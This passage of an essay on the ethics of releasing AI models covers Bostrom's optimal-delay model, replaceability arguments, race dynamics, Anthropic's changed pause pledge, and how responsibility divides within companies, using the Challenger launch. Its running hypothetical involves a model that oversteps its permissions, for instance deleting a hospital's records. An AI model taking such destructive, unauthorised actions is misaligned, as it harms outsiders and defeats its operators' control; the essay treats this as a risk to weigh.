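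A developer can also wait, and Bostrom's next model asks for how long. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

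| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Waiting for safety work is pointless if the work achieves little, and the wait can be short if the work is very fast. The longest delays are justified between these extremes, when safety work lowers the risk at a moderate pace. By the same break-even calculation, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year is expected to save more lives by lowering the risk than it loses by delaying AI's benefits.

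Bostrom's figures probably overstate the harm of waiting. A yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but the figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies, and the best delay is often longer.

He adds that giving less weight to distant years and being averse to gambling with one's life both favour waiting longer, but a better quality of life after the launch favours going sooner. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, while the young have more time to wait, so extra concern for the worst off tends to favour speed.

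The most important refinement is that Bostrom often recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. He also expects that after some months or years they will have solved the easier problems, so further waiting will achieve less. In a version with safety tests, the developer launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance.

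The example model is already finished, so even Bostrom's case for speed allows a short pause to study and repair it. He warns that pauses can go wrong, for instance by coming too early, moving work to less careful developers, or becoming permanent bans. He thinks a leading developer avoids many of these problems if it uses part of its lead to pause.

### Replies to Bostrom

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger gambles. Critics of Bostrom's paper object that he has calculated what would suit people who care about little besides their own survival.

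Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) calls the paper accelerationist and complains that it ignores consent, future generations and what living people want. He points out that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the simple model, this happens if waiting doesn't improve safety, since a 5% chance of living 1,400 years averages 70 years. Häggström guesses that an ordinary person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, and someone with months to live might well answer differently.

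The researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was discussed on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes, as if a planner could decide when to operate by adding up years of life. People also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse a view that counts only existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more complicated one. He added that concern for one's children favours a later launch and concern for one's parents an earlier one. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that nobody should use its numbers as a release policy. Bostrom himself says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He had planned a companion analysis that would include future generations,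 but said when he posted the paper on the forum that it might never get done.

Other commenters pointed out outcomes that Bostrom's model omits. AI might leave many people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, and including that possibility would lower the acceptable risk. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would make longer delays reasonable, and his paper suggests that if ageing were about to slow by 90%, waiting 50 years might make sense. The example model could contribute to such progress, so releasing a fairly safe medical model soon might be a reason to wait longer before releasing a much more dangerous one.

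### What the responsibility view must accept

Someone who holds the responsibility view has to accept that people can die because a developer chose to withhold a model. The developer owes those people reasons too, and the reasons have to be more specific than a wish to be careful. It should be able to explain what it will do during the delay, what result would end the delay, and why it can't give some patients the benefits in the meantime.

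She must also accept that a developer sometimes has a duty to release a model. If the model would prevent a great deal of harm, the remaining risk is small, and more testing would teach the developer little, the developer ought to make it available to those who can use it well, even at some loss to itself. A board that shelved such a model because another product was more profitable would wrong the patients.

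If the example model really would save 6 million lives a year, withholding it from everyone during the week-long fix would mean about 115,000 deaths it could have prevented. Saving shopkeepers from losing some orders couldn't justify that delay, though lowering the risk of a catastrophe might. The developer can avoid most of the conflict by giving medical institutes supervised access now and making everyone else wait for the fix. If that weren't possible, and the only danger was to records and orders, the developer should release the model at once, warn people, and compensate Ms Smith.

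## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

The developer of the example model has a rival four months behind. If the developer withholds the model, the rival will probably release something similar before long, so withholding may seem pointless. This is the replaceability argument, which holds that an act matters little, or that the person who does it has an excuse, because someone else would do it anyway. It usually runs three claims together:

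1. My restraint changes nothing.
2. My restraint makes things worse, because a less careful rival takes the lead.
3. So I am not to blame for releasing.

A developer can't consistently claim about the same release both that restraint changes nothing and that it makes things worse. These first two claims are predictions about rivals, and evidence could disprove either. The third is a moral judgement, which might be wrong even if one of the predictions is right.

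### How much a rival changes

Holding back a model can delay harm even if someone else will release a similar one later. Häggström finds the opposing idea, that restraint changes nothing, in Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". On the invented figures used earlier, the example model's oversteps would cost outsiders $1 million a month. If the rival's model had the same flaw and would take over the same customers four months later, releasing now would add four months of losses, or $4 million, rather than years of losses.

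The benefits of releasing shrink in the same way. Patients would get the faster research four months sooner, but they would have got it eventually from the rival. A rival therefore weakens the case for releasing as well as the case for withholding. But it doesn't reduce what patients lose from a short delay. If the developer holds the model back for six weeks, patients go without the faster research for those weeks, because the rival's model isn't out yet.

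The prediction can also be wrong. The rival might find a fault in its model or run out of money, or it might rush its release only because the developer has already launched. A company can use the same argument to justify doing nothing. For example, two developers might each shelve an unprofitable medical model because they expect the other to supply one, leaving patients without either model.

People who say that their restraint changes nothing sometimes mean that their share of the harm is tiny. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes only one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but all the bowls are empty again. Glover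 concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch, the same as the week before.

By the same reasoning, a developer that makes a dangerous ability arrive one month sooner can't ignore that month just because other companies brought it forward by another eleven. But Glover's bandits aren't replaceable, because if one had stayed at home, 100 beans would have stayed in the bowls.

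Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses cases in which one person's restraint would change nothing. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we judged each shot only by the difference it made, neither gunman would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He applied this to a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases every victim's pain by too little to feel.

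Parfit's cases show that a gunman can be to blame even though his restraint wouldn't have saved the man. Two companies that both release models with the same dangerous ability are in a similar position. His argument fits less well when a rival would release only if the developer didn't, because then the developer's release doesn't combine with another company's.

### George and the zealous chemist

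In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man without scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly than George would.

In this case refusing does make things worse, so utilitarians would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious. Williams doubted that it was right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do, and that George would lose his integrity if he had to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans made that useful.

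George may therefore be allowed to refuse even though a worse man will take his place. The case doesn't show that he would be to blame for accepting. If he took the job to slow the research down, and succeeded, he would have a fair justification. But if he worked as fast as the zealous chemist to keep his post, the laboratory would get its weapons just as soon. And if every reluctant chemist accepted the colleague's argument, the laboratory would never be short of staff.

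An AI company has less right than George to stay out just to keep its conscience clear, because the public's safety matters more than how the company sees itself. It should therefore take seriously the possibility that withholding a model would let a careless rival lead. But like George, it can justify taking part only if it remains more careful than the rival it displaces.

### A game with two developers

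Suppose a developer and its rival each have a risky model and can either hold it until it is safer or release it now. The table lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds, the developer gets 3 by holding and 4 by releasing. If the rival releases, the developer gets 1 by holding and 2 by releasing. Releasing is therefore the selfish choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each by holding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

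These payoffs leave out Ms Smith and everyone else outside the two companies, so they explain why a developer would release but don't show that releasing is morally acceptable. Häggström compares companies that follow their market incentives because someone else would build the technology anyway to players who always choose the selfish option in such games. He calls this antisocial and points out that explaining a behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it.

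Now suppose releasing alone is dangerous enough to threaten the company that does it, so the payoff for releasing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 while the others stay the same. If the rival releases, the developer still does better by releasing too. But if the rival holds, the developer gets 3 by holding and only 2.5 by releasing. Even a selfish company now has reason to hold if it is confident enough that the other will.

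How much assurance is enough? Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is better when

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

Suppose each of two developers will hold back its model if it sees a 70% chance that the other will do the same, but will release at 60%. If both put the chance at 60%, both release. Each then takes the other's release as proof that it was right to expect one, even though both would have held back if they had trusted each other slightly more.

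A developer that releases a dangerous system because it expects a rival to do so anyway owes the people it endangers good evidence for that expectation, especially if it profits from the belief. It should also help the rival trust it, for instance by letting independent parties check that it is holding back its own release. Guesses about rivals would matter less if all developers were under the same limits.

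The physicist Joseph Rotblat's experience shows how such a belief can be mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that he realised in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Häggström suspects a similar mistake about China, whose leaders he says are unlikely to be keener than American leaders to destroy the world.

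A developer that cares about outsiders should also count the harm its own release adds. If that harm is 1.5, the value of releasing alone in the original table falls from 4 to 2.5 and the value of releasing alongside the rival falls from 2 to 0.5, so holding is best whatever the rival does. But if the second release would add no further harm, releasing alongside the rival is still worth 2, and assurance that the rival will hold matters again. So even a developer that cares a great deal about outsiders may still need to know whether its restraint would change anything.

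### When one optimist is enough

A harmful release can happen without any selfishness. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse" that arises when any one of several people can go ahead alone with something that affects everyone. Suppose five developers could each release the same model, the release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

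1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 41%

With ten developers it is 65%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

When a developer correctly judges the release harmful, the chance that at least one of the other four gets it wrong is 34%, so its restraint keeps the model off the market about two times in three. The 41% therefore doesn't mean that someone else will release the model anyway. If all five assumed that someone would, and so released it themselves, the chance of release would be 100%.

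If a release would be good, at least one of the five developers will probably make it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly withholding the model, the chance that they all do is only one in 100,000. A developer that is unsure can therefore be somewhat cautious if others already have the same model. For the first four months, the developer of the example model can't rely on others having it.

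The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good. If a beneficial release needs the approval of five executives, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the company will withhold the model 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a possible example.

They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to go ahead alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest that developers could share their evidence and try to agree, or that each could require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should proceed whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four people deciding separately should wait until her estimate exceeds zero by the typical size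 of an error. Developers could also defer to a law or a majority vote while keeping their own opinions.

If the five developers in the example decided by majority vote, they would approve the harmful release less than 1% of the time. American biologists made a similar group decision in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines.

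The obvious objection is that people who acted alone have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others who could have leaked them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that history may not favour conformity. They answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case some unilateral action brought them closer to the right balance.

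They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They may be right, but the principle then depends on who votes. A vote among AI developers would leave out Ms Smith and any company that had stopped building such models because it thought them too dangerous.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful too. Developers use similar methods and read much of the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% instead of 41%, but a vote wouldn't lower it. Profit also gives every developer a reason to overestimate the benefits of release, and voting doesn't remove a bias that most voters share.

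### Anthropic's Race to the Top

A careful company might join the race to change how its rivals behave. Amodei gives this as a founding reason for Anthropic and calls it the "Race to the Top". Anthropic develops and publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt. Responsible practices attract good staff, so competitors have to match those practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

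He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits "a real tension", because the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and being ahead also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz replies in thezvi that Anthropic is then running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. He thinks even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", which would make this a bad trade. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has accused the company of being locked in a race.

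Häggström, writing before Amodei's essay, describes a history that gives reason to doubt this argument. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal and distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could argue that the world would be safer with it in the race, which now has four companies. Anthropic may still have been right to join, because the other three might be less careful without it, but they might also be slower.

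The theory is right only if the gain in safety outweighs the added risk from faster releases. In the earlier calculation, ten releases at a 2% risk each gave an 18% chance of catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the risk of each release to 1.5%, but competition from Anthropic leads companies to make more releases in the same period. The total risk would fall to 17% with 12 releases but rise to 19% with 14.

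Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but rivals' behavior could still provide evidence for or against the theory that Anthropic improves their practices. The theory would gain support if rivals adopted demanding practices soon after Anthropic did, kept them when they became inconvenient, and had internal records showing that they did so because of recruits or customers. It would lose support if rivals copied only the easy ones, or repeatedly cut their testing short to respond to Anthropic's launches.

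The evidence is mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund count 11 companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for when capabilities or test results require particular safeguards or a halt. They also write that these frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that Anthropic can influence others, but weaker evidence that others would follow it in delaying a product, which is harder than publishing a document.

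Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's latest framework, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he has become less confident that competition over the wording of such frameworks improves what companies do. He now expects more from companies whose staff believe in the policy and set a practical example.

Anthropic also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. thezvi reports that neither company is giving them all of that access. So far, then, OpenAI has copied a weaker practice than the one Anthropic announced.

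Amodei's story about recruits is weaker evidence, because he has an interest in the theory and names no company or practice. The Raine lawsuit alleges that OpenAI rushed its testing to beat Google. If that is true, a competitor's launch can make a company less careful, and there is no obvious reason Anthropic's launches would be an exception.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic once seemed to promise restraint whatever its rivals did. It wrote in its 2023 framework that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

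Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, no longer makes this promise. It recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old pledge was not quite unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went further by allowing weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. But many people took the pledge to be binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. In a discussion below Karnofsky's post, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company.

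What has changed is mainly the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them, delaying development and release if necessary, in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
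- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

These promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In many plausible situations neither promise would apply, because a rival is close behind and at least one company can't or won't show that its model is safe. If the policy covered the example model, the developer could well be free to go ahead because a rival with unknown safeguards is four months behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

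Anthropic's main argument for the change is that its restraint could make things worse. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave staff a reason to find that a model wasn't dangerous, because admitting that it was could force Anthropic to pause for years. He also thinks some companies would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, at least one rival in the game still gets a payoff of 4 for releasing alone, so no assurance from Anthropic would persuade it to hold. He thinks the company in the lead is often the most credible one to propose that everyone stop racing. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some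 circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance.

These are good reasons not to make a rigid promise, but they are weaker reasons for a condition so demanding that one careless company can release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Careful rivals had more reason to hold back if they believed Anthropic would too, and the change may make them less sure of that. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think an actual pause would have warned governments more credibly than a published report admitting high risk will.

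Still, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The new policy also requires regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. Readers can at least see when Anthropic thinks a risk is high and why it is going ahead.

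Another critic in the discussion of Karnofsky's post observes that a cautious developer stops being cautious if it moves as fast as it can to keep up with a reckless one. Anthropic's argument therefore works only while the company accepts delays or costs that its rivals would refuse, just as George's presence in the laboratory helps only while he slows the research.

A developer with a lead can make some of those delays without any promise from a rival. The developer of the example model can spend a week on the fix and still be almost four months ahead, so it can't justify skipping that week by saying that someone else would take the lead. A longer delay would use up more of the lead, which the developer might want later to study a more dangerous model. If the developer needed six months, the rival's plans and safeguards would matter a great deal, and the developer would have to find out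 what they were.

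## How responsibility divides among the people in a company

Suppose a developer releases the example model and it deletes a hospital's records. An engineer trained the model, an evaluator measured the 2%, a manager skipped the fix, a chief executive approved the launch, and the board let her. Each of them can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

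The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, restate her four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety locks and dismissed early reports, and hospital staff had grown used to ignoring the machine's error messages. A case like this differs from a responsibility gap because there are too many candidates for blame.

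### Why somebody is still responsible

Thompson thinks we should look for the individuals responsible for a mistake, rather than blame the chief executive for everything or blame only the company. The chief executive may have had no way of preventing a particular mistake. Blaming only the company treats the evaluator who warned everyone just like the manager who skipped the fix. Thompson doesn't object to fining companies as well.

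In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Normally an act is a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. By that test, neither of Parfit's two gunmen, who shoot the same victim at once and would each have killed him alone, caused the death. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to cause the outcome. If two executives can each approve a launch alone and both sign, neither can avoid responsibility by arguing that the other's approval would have been enough.

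He also recommends describing the outcome precisely, since it may be impossible to say who caused "the harm from AI" but easy to say who left out a week of repairs.

Responsibility for a decision doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of people who share it. If two executives knowingly approve a reckless launch, neither is only half to blame, and adding a third executive wouldn't reduce the blame to a third each.

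### What a person's share depends on

Many technical staff bear responsibility mainly because of what they know. Dent (2018) argues in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that researchers have a personal obligation to be open about their systems, because the agencies that deploy these systems usually can't assess them on their own. Thompson holds executives responsible for the kinds of mistakes they should have expected from their staff, for instance because the company rewarded fast work.

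Responsibility also depends on control over the decision. Persson and Hedlund argue that any distribution of responsibility has to take ability into account, but add that ability can change. A company that makes an evaluator responsible for finding dangers should therefore give her the time and access to find them.

How close a person is to a harm depends partly on how many other people's choices lie between their act and the harm. If a model deletes records, the engineer who gave it permission to delete files is closer to the harm than one who maintains the office network. Responsibility also depends on how easily someone else could have made the same contribution. Being replaceable doesn't by itself excuse anyone, but a specialist whom the company can't replace has more power to delay a launch, or to make one possible, than one of a hundred people doing similar work.

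The last factor is shared purpose: a person bears more responsibility if they want what the plan is meant to achieve. A contractor who repairs the company's laptops may not care whether the model launches, while a manager who wants it released before anyone reads the test results intends the reckless part of the plan.

Philosophers disagree about how much these differences matter. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part, so almost any crew member could truthfully have said that the city would have burned without him. Kutz still holds each of them accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally did his part in a common project. On this view, an engineer who knowingly works towards a reckless launch is accountable for it even if her work made no difference.

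In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong was, how freely and knowingly the person acted, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They discuss aid workers in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide, where some of the killers had taken over. The workers' food and medicine helped the killers keep control. But the workers didn't share the killers' aims, and the refugees needed help, so staying could be the right choice despite some complicity.

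Kutz explains well why the bomber crews can't all be innocent just because there were so many of them. But people in a company share a purpose less closely than those crews did. An engineer may have joined to speed up medical research and argued against the launch. Lepora and Goodin's approach distinguishes her from the executive who ignored her, so it is more useful for dividing responsibility. Under either theory, no one is complicit in a launch that was right, and both theories apply equally to a board that wrongly shelves a model that patients need.

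### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people involved, so we know in unusual detail who knew what.

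Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew the seals were a problem. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past a seal than on a later, warmer flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing the joint is like shoving a brick into a crack rather than a sponge. He had sent a memo to Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, the previous July, according to the Online Ethics Center. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C).

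On a conference call the evening before, the engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F. Their evidence was incomplete, since some soot had also got past a seal at 75°F and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the danger. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule at the last minute and that NASA might have to wait until April.

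Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for delay, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call recommending a launch.

Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Lund testified that Thiokol instead tried that evening to prove that the rocket wouldn't work, and couldn't. This meant the engineers could lose the argument even if they were right about the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that proving the rocket wouldn't work was impossible, since five of the seals didn't fail.

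The officials with the final say never heard about it. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, acknowledged deciding not to take the matter higher. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, shortly after the call, but they discussed the weather at sea, where ships were to recover the boosters. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead that day if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

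The people involved were answerable for different things:

- Boisjoly had explained the danger and had no authority to stop the launch, so he bears little of the blame. He could perhaps have spoken again when Reinartz asked the whole call for objections and heard none.
- Lund had both the engineers' evidence and the authority to stand by it. He said he should have noticed that the burden of proof had switched, which is an admission of carelessness more than an excuse.
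- Mason had an argument for launching, because O-rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed in tests. But he is answerable for turning an engineering question into a management one. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate a major customer.
- Mulloy and Reinartz are answerable for pressing Thiokol and for keeping the dispute from their superiors.
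- Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, had a fair excuse for that night's decision, since nobody had told them. Their excuse for the reporting system is weaker, at least as far as they could have improved it. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on the seals for six launches in a row without either of them knowing.

Each organisation also relied on the other's judgement. Hardy wouldn't launch without Thiokol's approval, and Thiokol's managers doubted their own engineers because Marshall did. All of this would have been just as careless if the seal had held.

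### Responsibility for how a company decides

Thompson thinks that even after we have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may be far greater than their separate faults seem to explain. No one on the conference call before the Challenger launch intended to risk seven lives for a schedule. The commission traced the accident back years, to managers at NASA and Thiokol who first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

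Thompson would hold people responsible for the design of the organisation. Someone who knows that warnings aren't reaching the top, and could fix this, is responsible for the resulting harm if she doesn't. But often the people who designed the system have left, or those who knew about the fault couldn't fix it. He therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people in advance to watch for such faults and correct them. These people should be independent and well informed, which is difficult because those who know most about a company tend to depend on it.

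Thompson warns against blaming the system to excuse everyone in it. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and he argues that this made its report less useful. Unless investigators separate bad decisions from bad structures, nobody can tell which to change. The same distinction is needed for the warnings that OpenAI missed before its July 2026 incident.

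### Shares in the example model

Suppose the developer of the example model launches it without the fix. The table shows roughly what the people involved would know, what they could do about the launch, and what they would mainly have to answer for.

| Role | Knowledge of the danger | Control over the launch | Closeness to the launch | Ease of replacement | Mainly answerable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
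| Evaluator | High | Low | Medium | Low | Accurate, clear results |
| Training engineer | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Flaws she could have fixed or reported |
| Product manager | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Who gets access, and when |
| Head of safety | High | Medium | High | Low | Judging whether the safeguards are enough |
| Chief executive | High | High | High | Low | The decision and how she reached it |
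| Director | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Questioning and overseeing the executive |
| Investor | Low | Low | Low | High | Any pressure to launch or delay |

The table's entries are starting points, and a person's conduct can change them a great deal. If the evaluator hid half the oversteps, she would be more to blame than a chief executive who had every reason to trust her. An investor who threatened to remove the chief executive unless she launched by Friday would have far more control than the table shows. Shared purpose isn't in the table because it depends on the person more than the job. Two product managers might set the same launch date, one to get the model to patients and the other to earn a bonus before anyone noticed the flaw.

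Dividing responsibility among many people can also delay a model that ought to be released. A lawyer asks for another review, the head of safety wants one more test, and the product manager waits for both. Six months later patients still don't have the model, although nobody decided to withhold it. If the chief executive knew about the delay, she is responsible for not making a decision.

### Common excuses

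Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that AI developers, meaning individual engineers and data scientists, are central to the industry but marginal as moral agents. They compare developers' statements in earlier studies with Thompson's and Nissenbaum's work on the problem of many hands. Devdiscourse's summary, *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), lists four excuses: that developers answer only for the uses they intended, that they couldn't have known, that they had to follow orders, and that the harm was inevitable.

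A more general excuse is that others decided. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Tricia Griffin says that developers who contribute only a small piece of a system have plausible deniability. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives, but still expects developers to account for their own choices. An evaluator who clearly reported the 2% can fairly say that others decided to launch, but a product manager who left the figure out of the board's briefing can't, because the directors decided based on what he gave them.

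"I was told to" is sometimes a good excuse, but it seldom means that a person had no choice. Thompson cites Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we judge him by the options he had. An engineer who would lose her job and her visa by refusing an order deserves less blame for obeying than a wealthy colleague with other job offers. Griffin and her co-authors point out that developers often have some discretion even under orders, for instance over a model's settings. An evaluator under orders can likewise still record the correct number. Whether staff must also speak up or resign is a further question about what they owe.

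The manager who skipped the week-long fix is answerable for the oversteps it would have prevented, though some would probably have remained. Expecting harm gives a developer more reason to reduce it, even if people who call a harm inevitable are right that no useful model is free of faults. If the developer can justify the release by the patients' need, it doesn't have to excuse the release by calling the harm inevitable.

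Two related excuses, ignorance and having intended only good uses, are harder to judge. Griffin and her co-authors reply that developers who can foresee misuse should design against it, and that developers are in the best position to anticipate it because they select and refine the data. This is too hard on some developers. An engineer working on one component may have no idea who will use the finished model. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* draws on interviews with 40 developers, and Griffin says many of the people she has interviewed saw the ethical side of their work but felt they lacked the tools or support to make good decisions. People who agree to such interviews may well care more about ethics than their colleagues do. Griffin also wants employers to stop withholding information from developers. An engineer whose managers hid test results from her has a good excuse, and hiding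 them makes the managers more responsible.

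## What the commitment asks of leaders

Directors and chief executives have the heaviest duties in a company because they can order or stop a release and can see test results that outsiders can't. These duties start before a launch and continue long after it, and they also apply when leaders withhold a model.

### Showing that the risk is acceptable

Leaders should have to show that the risk is acceptable before they release a model, because their company creates the risk and has most of the evidence. On the night before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol's managers instead expected their engineers to prove that the rocket would fail.

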